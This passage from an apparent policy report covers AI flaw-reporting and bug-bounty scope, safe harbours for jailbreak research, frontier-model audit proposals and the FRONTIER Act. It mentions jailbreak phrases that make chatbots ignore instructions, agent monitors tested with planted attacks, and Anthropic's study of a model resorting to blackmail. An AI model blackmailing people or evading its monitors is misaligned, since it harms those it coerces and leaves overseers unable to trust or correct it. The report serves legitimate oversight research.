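| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but they clearly show that companies mostly welcomed reports of stolen data or models and often rejected reports about their models' outputs. Yet harmful content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported AI incidents in the study, and only 5% of the companies accepted such problems as reportable flaws. News coverage probably inflates the 41% figure, because a chatbot's false statement is easier to notice than a break-in the company quietly fixes.

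The companies gave practical reasons for the exclusions. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all of them "may be completely infeasible". OpenAI said that model safety problems were not separate flaws it could fix directly. Meta cited results that nobody could reliably reproduce. These are sensible reasons not to pay a bounty for every objectionable answer, but they don't justify forbidding people to count such answers and publish the total.

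The study covers written policies up to August 2025. It could not see private programmes or test whether companies did what their policies promised.

### Sharing reports of AI flaws

A flaw in one model may also affect its competitors and every business that builds on it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 follow-up to the safe harbour proposal, addresses this problem. Piao and colleagues summarise its recommendations as standard reports, legal protection, and a way to pass reports along the supply chain.

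Suppose a student finds a phrase that makes an airline's chatbot ignore its instructions. The airline built the chatbot on another company's model, and the phrase also works on a rival company's model. Today the student might have to find three reporting channels, or might tell only the airline, which can't fix either model. With a shared system, the student could file one report giving the phrase, the model versions, how often it worked and when the details would become public. A coordinator would send it to all three companies.

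Each extra recipient could leak the phrase before anyone had fixed the problem, so the coordinator would have to limit who saw it. A shared system could also send bad reports to more recipients. The developers of curl, the file-transfer program, said they were closing their bounty programme because of a flood of poor AI-written reports, according to pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026). Requiring working evidence on a standard form would help, though somebody would still have to check the evidence.

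### What has changed since the proposal

Bounty platforms have done more than the largest developers to adopt the legal safe harbour. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, introduced a version for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise to refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if others bring claims over authorised work, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). The safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls.

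Under HackerOne's guidance, a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and may not withdraw protection afterwards. The guidance does not mention suspended accounts or appeals, so it leaves out most of the technical safe harbour. Companies must also opt in to it, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbour for conventional security research applies by default to new programmes. Even the older one covered only 29% of the 590 programmes that pwnkit counted in May 2026. Pwnkit makes an AI tool for finding flaws and has not released its data, so the figure is only a rough guide.

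Anthropic has kept the power to decide who followed its rules in good faith, which the 2024 proposal criticised. In its public bounty policy of May 2026, it promises not to sue people who, "in our sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow those rules. The policy excludes jailbreaks and harmful content, though Anthropic invites people to report them by email. The policy it replaced also excluded adversarial testing of models. X's terms from 15 January 2026 go further and expressly forbid jailbreaking and prompt injection meant to override safety controls, according to PiunikaWeb (2025).

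American officials have not settled the legal questions either. In 2022 the Justice Department said that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. HackerOne asked it to explain how this applied to AI, but by January 2026 the department had issued no guidance on the question, CyberScoop reported. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said the existing policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne also cites the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, who called on the US Copyright Office to extend its exemption for security research to AI safety research. The extension would protect researchers from copyright claims even by companies that have made no promises to researchers, but it would not stop those companies from closing the researchers' accounts.

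## Proposals for required audits and public evidence

A safe harbour would protect outsiders who test a company's products, but it would not give them access to the company's internal records. METR and other evaluators have seen such records only on terms the companies accepted. Some reformers want independent auditors to check developers' safety claims, eventually as a legal requirement. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks most of those claims are too vague to audit and wants outsiders to gather evidence and publish it.

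### What current rules require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also report the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. The law does not require developers to hire outside evaluators, so one that used none could apparently comply by disclosing that. New York's RAISE Act also focuses on published safety plans and incident reports.

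By July 2026, Illinois lawmakers had passed a bill that Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026) describes as the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models).

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has stricter requirements for developers than California's rules, but signing it is voluntary. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose large-scale risks. They can skip this if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if they searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. Signing helps a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

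The White House Accord on Super Intelligence includes a promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but it is only a set of pledges. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups said that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

### Four levels of assurance

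*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) sets out a detailed plan for such audits. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024 over its limits on publishing, now works at AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. The paper's more than 40 authors, who do not all endorse every proposal, include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, organizations that could get more work if audits became common.

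An auditor would verify what a company says about its safety and security, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. It would examine the whole company, including models that only staff use.

Audits differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust, so the paper proposes four "AI Assurance Levels":

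| Level | What the auditor can establish | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Starting point for all frontier developers; matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more private information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
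| AAL-3 | More again, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a company claims that its monitors check everything its internal agents do. In the lowest level of audit, the auditor might read the company's description of the monitors and look at logs the company had selected. At the next level, the auditor might question the engineers who ran the system and choose which days to inspect. To rule out deception, the auditor would have to show that nobody had altered the logs or run agents on computers the company hadn't mentioned.

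METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which took many of the company's answers on trust, seem closest to AAL-1.

Auditors would get more access at higher levels of assurance. They might need to interview staff and see a model's internal workings, its training records, how the company divides its computing power, and the minutes of safety decisions. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises. An AI system could summarise material that the company will not show outsiders, but the auditors would have to trust the summary.

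Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire. Each report would state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and a major change to the model or its safeguards would trigger another review. This would stop a company from quoting an old audit as evidence about a new product, though it would not bring back a retired model.

To keep auditors independent, the paper recommends that they disclose their financial ties and wait before joining a company they have audited or auditing one they have worked for. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditors would choose their own measures rather than only confirming the company's. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

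### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it would require more from bigger companies.

A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an auditor each year to report whether it had followed its own safety framework. A company could do well in this audit by following an undemanding framework. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its framework and safeguards were good enough.

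Under the bill, a model is good enough if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Catastrophic risk is the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A verifier would therefore have to weigh benefits like faster drug discovery against a small chance of a deadly attack, and two competent, honest verifiers could easily disagree.

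The verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether the response was adequate. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use.

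The bill would also give verifiers the right to access the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. Companies could impose security rules, but verifiers would have to report any significant limits on their access. This would make meta-transparency, which Apollo and Transluce had to negotiate, a legal duty.

Under the bill, officials could read the full report, so the company would no longer have the final say over what the government knew. The public would see only the version the company published after removing trade secrets and other sensitive material. The bill's rules on verification give the verifier no separate right to publish. Companies would have to describe and justify each redaction, and federal or participating state officials could ask the Commerce Department to review any that seemed too broad. Much of what Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment might still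 qualify as a trade secret.

### The bill's prospects

The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and it was still with them in September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills that committees had approved that summer had reached the full House by then.

OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in October that many Democrats consider it unacceptable because it would override some state AI laws. They expected no AI bill to pass before the end of the year. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) described an alternative from Cantwell, the senior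 Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, who wants both the government and independent experts to oversee frontier models.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, when the FRONTIER Act will lapse unless the outgoing Congress passes it. Its sponsors could introduce it again. The morning after the election, one journalist, Hashim (2026), predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that a stronger bill would pass in early 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. Such a bill would still need some Republican votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

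### Who pays the auditor

Supporters of AI audits often compare them to financial audits. A listed company hires an accounting firm, shows it private records and publishes the firm's opinion, which investors rely on without seeing the records. Brundage and colleagues argue that AI developers could share secrets with auditors in the same way.

In financial auditing, the client pays the auditor, so an auditor that objects too often may lose the client. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while also earning large consulting fees from it. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

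Under the FRONTIER Act, companies would still choose and pay their auditors. For the annual audit, the bill forbids payment that depends on the result and bars the company and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other. A company could still choose a more agreeable auditor the following year. For licensed verifiers, the bill leaves the conflict-of-interest rules to the Commerce Department and would have Congress's auditors report each year on whether the verifiers are independent.

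Verifiers would also face less legal pressure than accountants, whom investors can sue over negligent or fraudulent audits. The bill would protect a licensed verifier from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proved by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. This protection may attract firms that would otherwise refuse the work, but the main penalty for a careless assessment would then be the loss of a licence.

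Fathom, which supports the bill, expects competing verifiers to improve because the government could revoke the licences of those whose work proved unreliable. But when serious failures are rare, a bad verifier could go undetected for years. If a verifier approved a company with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of no catastrophe in ten years would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The Commerce Department would therefore have to find bad verifiers by inspecting their work, and the bill lets it order extra assessments to reproduce a verifier's findings.

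Evaluators already use several kinds of funding. Anthropic pays Accenture, while METR relies on outside funders. Donations remove the client's financial leverage over the evaluator, but they may not be enough to fund audits of every large developer twice a year.

A levy on developers might work better. For example, six developers could each pay $20 million a year into a fund, and a public body would assign auditors and pay them from it. An auditor could then report a serious failure without losing the company's business. The public body would need the expertise to choose auditors well and protection from politicians who want a particular answer. In financial regulation, fees on companies help fund the oversight board, but each company still pays its own auditor. The FRONTIER Act would also charge developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

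Accountants also have the advantage of mostly agreeing on how to measure revenue or debt. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that AI evaluators often struggle to build tests that measure what they want to measure, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) thinks the bill is a step forward but wants developers to keep records as events happen, so that an auditor who arrives months later doesn't have to rely on what staff remember.

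### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

In September 2026, Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that, for the danger of people losing control of AI, talk of verifying and auditing was premature. She was writing for herself rather than METR. She accepted that outsiders could usefully check companies' commitments, but thought that companies' claims about this danger were mostly too general to prove right or wrong. Nor did any company make public claims that covered all the important questions.

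Suppose a company writes that it has "robust monitoring" of its internal agents. An auditor can confirm that the monitors exist, but cannot judge whether they are robust until someone defines "robust". If the company instead writes that its monitors read every transcript within an hour and caught 95 of 100 planted attacks, an auditor can check the records and repeat the test. Even then, nobody would know whether catching 95 is enough, or whether the planted attacks resemble what a dangerous model would do.

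Cotra therefore wants evaluators to work more like scientists. They would pick an important question about risk, think of ways to test it, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they could. She calls this evidence transparency and gives three reasons for it.

More detailed public evidence would help companies learn from one another. Legal and social barriers make it hard for rivals to share detailed information privately, so they mostly learn about each other's work from public sources. Today's system cards and risk reports rarely contain enough detail for another company to copy a safety method.

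Scientists outside the companies could also help set standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less than the companies' employees from moving fast, so they might balance speed and safety differently.

Public evidence would also let readers judge how well an evaluator investigated, which they can't do from a verdict alone. A company would then gain less by inviting a friendly evaluator, because other experts could see what the evaluator missed.

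Cotra concedes that full transparency is impossible because evaluators have limited time and companies will insist on protecting intellectual property. Readers have to trust that the evaluator is not lying about what it saw. METR's report on the Hugging Face hack explained its methods but did not include its prompts or code, yet Cotra thinks a careful reader could interpret it about as well as she could.

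METR's November assessment of Anthropic, published six weeks later, fell well short of that because of the company's redactions. Anthropic's reason for them was that the details could help other developers. This conflicts with Cotra's first benefit, because she wants competitors to learn from the details. The conflict may be milder for safety work, since a company can describe how it tests its monitors without revealing how it trains its models. Evidence about the pace of AI research, however, largely shows how to do that research.

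Cotra's position also suits her employer, because METR specialises in the kind of investigation she recommends. But the third benefit she describes would expose METR to criticism too, which makes her argument look less self-serving.

The two approaches are more compatible than Cotra's warning suggests. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define their own measures, which answers part of her complaint about vague company claims. Her approach cannot make a company open its records, but the FRONTIER Act would provide a way to compel the largest developers. A law could also require more public evidence than the bill does. But if Congress sets detailed audit standards before anyone knows how to measure the danger, companies may put their effort into passing tests that mean little.

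### Norms for research papers

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes that safety researchers treat a claim of safety as false until it has survived serious attempts to disprove it, because a model that behaves well in 99.9% of tests may still fail disastrously in the rest. The proposal has eight principles, including independent verification, and a four-level scheme for disclosing evidence that might be dangerous or commercially sensitive. It aims to make research claims easier to check, and does not certify that any system is safe.

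In a pilot study, Navaie scored ten papers on AI alignment. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-teaming study of its main claim. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is 0% to about 28%, so Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common.

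The sample is small, and Navaie did all the scoring. The measure also penalizes new work, because a paper can't cite a replication that happens after publication. Anthropic's blackmail study would have scored zero in June 2025, even though several groups later reran it. Checking for replications a year or two after each paper appeared would be a better measure.

The cost of independent verification depends heavily on what a study releases. One group spent roughly $440 rerunning the blackmail experiment. If researchers could rerun each of the 1,178 safety papers counted by Strauss and colleagues for the same amount, model usage would cost around $520,000 in total, not counting the researchers' time.

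Investigations that need private access take far more work. METR's November assessment took one person roughly half a year. At that rate, checking all 1,178 papers would take one person nearly 600 years. A journal could reasonably demand an independent rerun when the code and prompts are public, but a funder or regulator would have to save deeper checks for the few claims behind a company's important decisions. Navaie's proposal allows for this by setting stricter requirements for some work than for the rest.

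Preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and planned tests before they see the results, requires far fewer resources. It can work even for secret material. Before testing its open-weight model, OpenAI could have posted a hash commitment to a document containing the thresholds it kept from METR, and shown METR the document afterwards. METR could then have checked whether OpenAI had changed the thresholds after seeing the scores, though it would still have had to judge whether they were strict enough.
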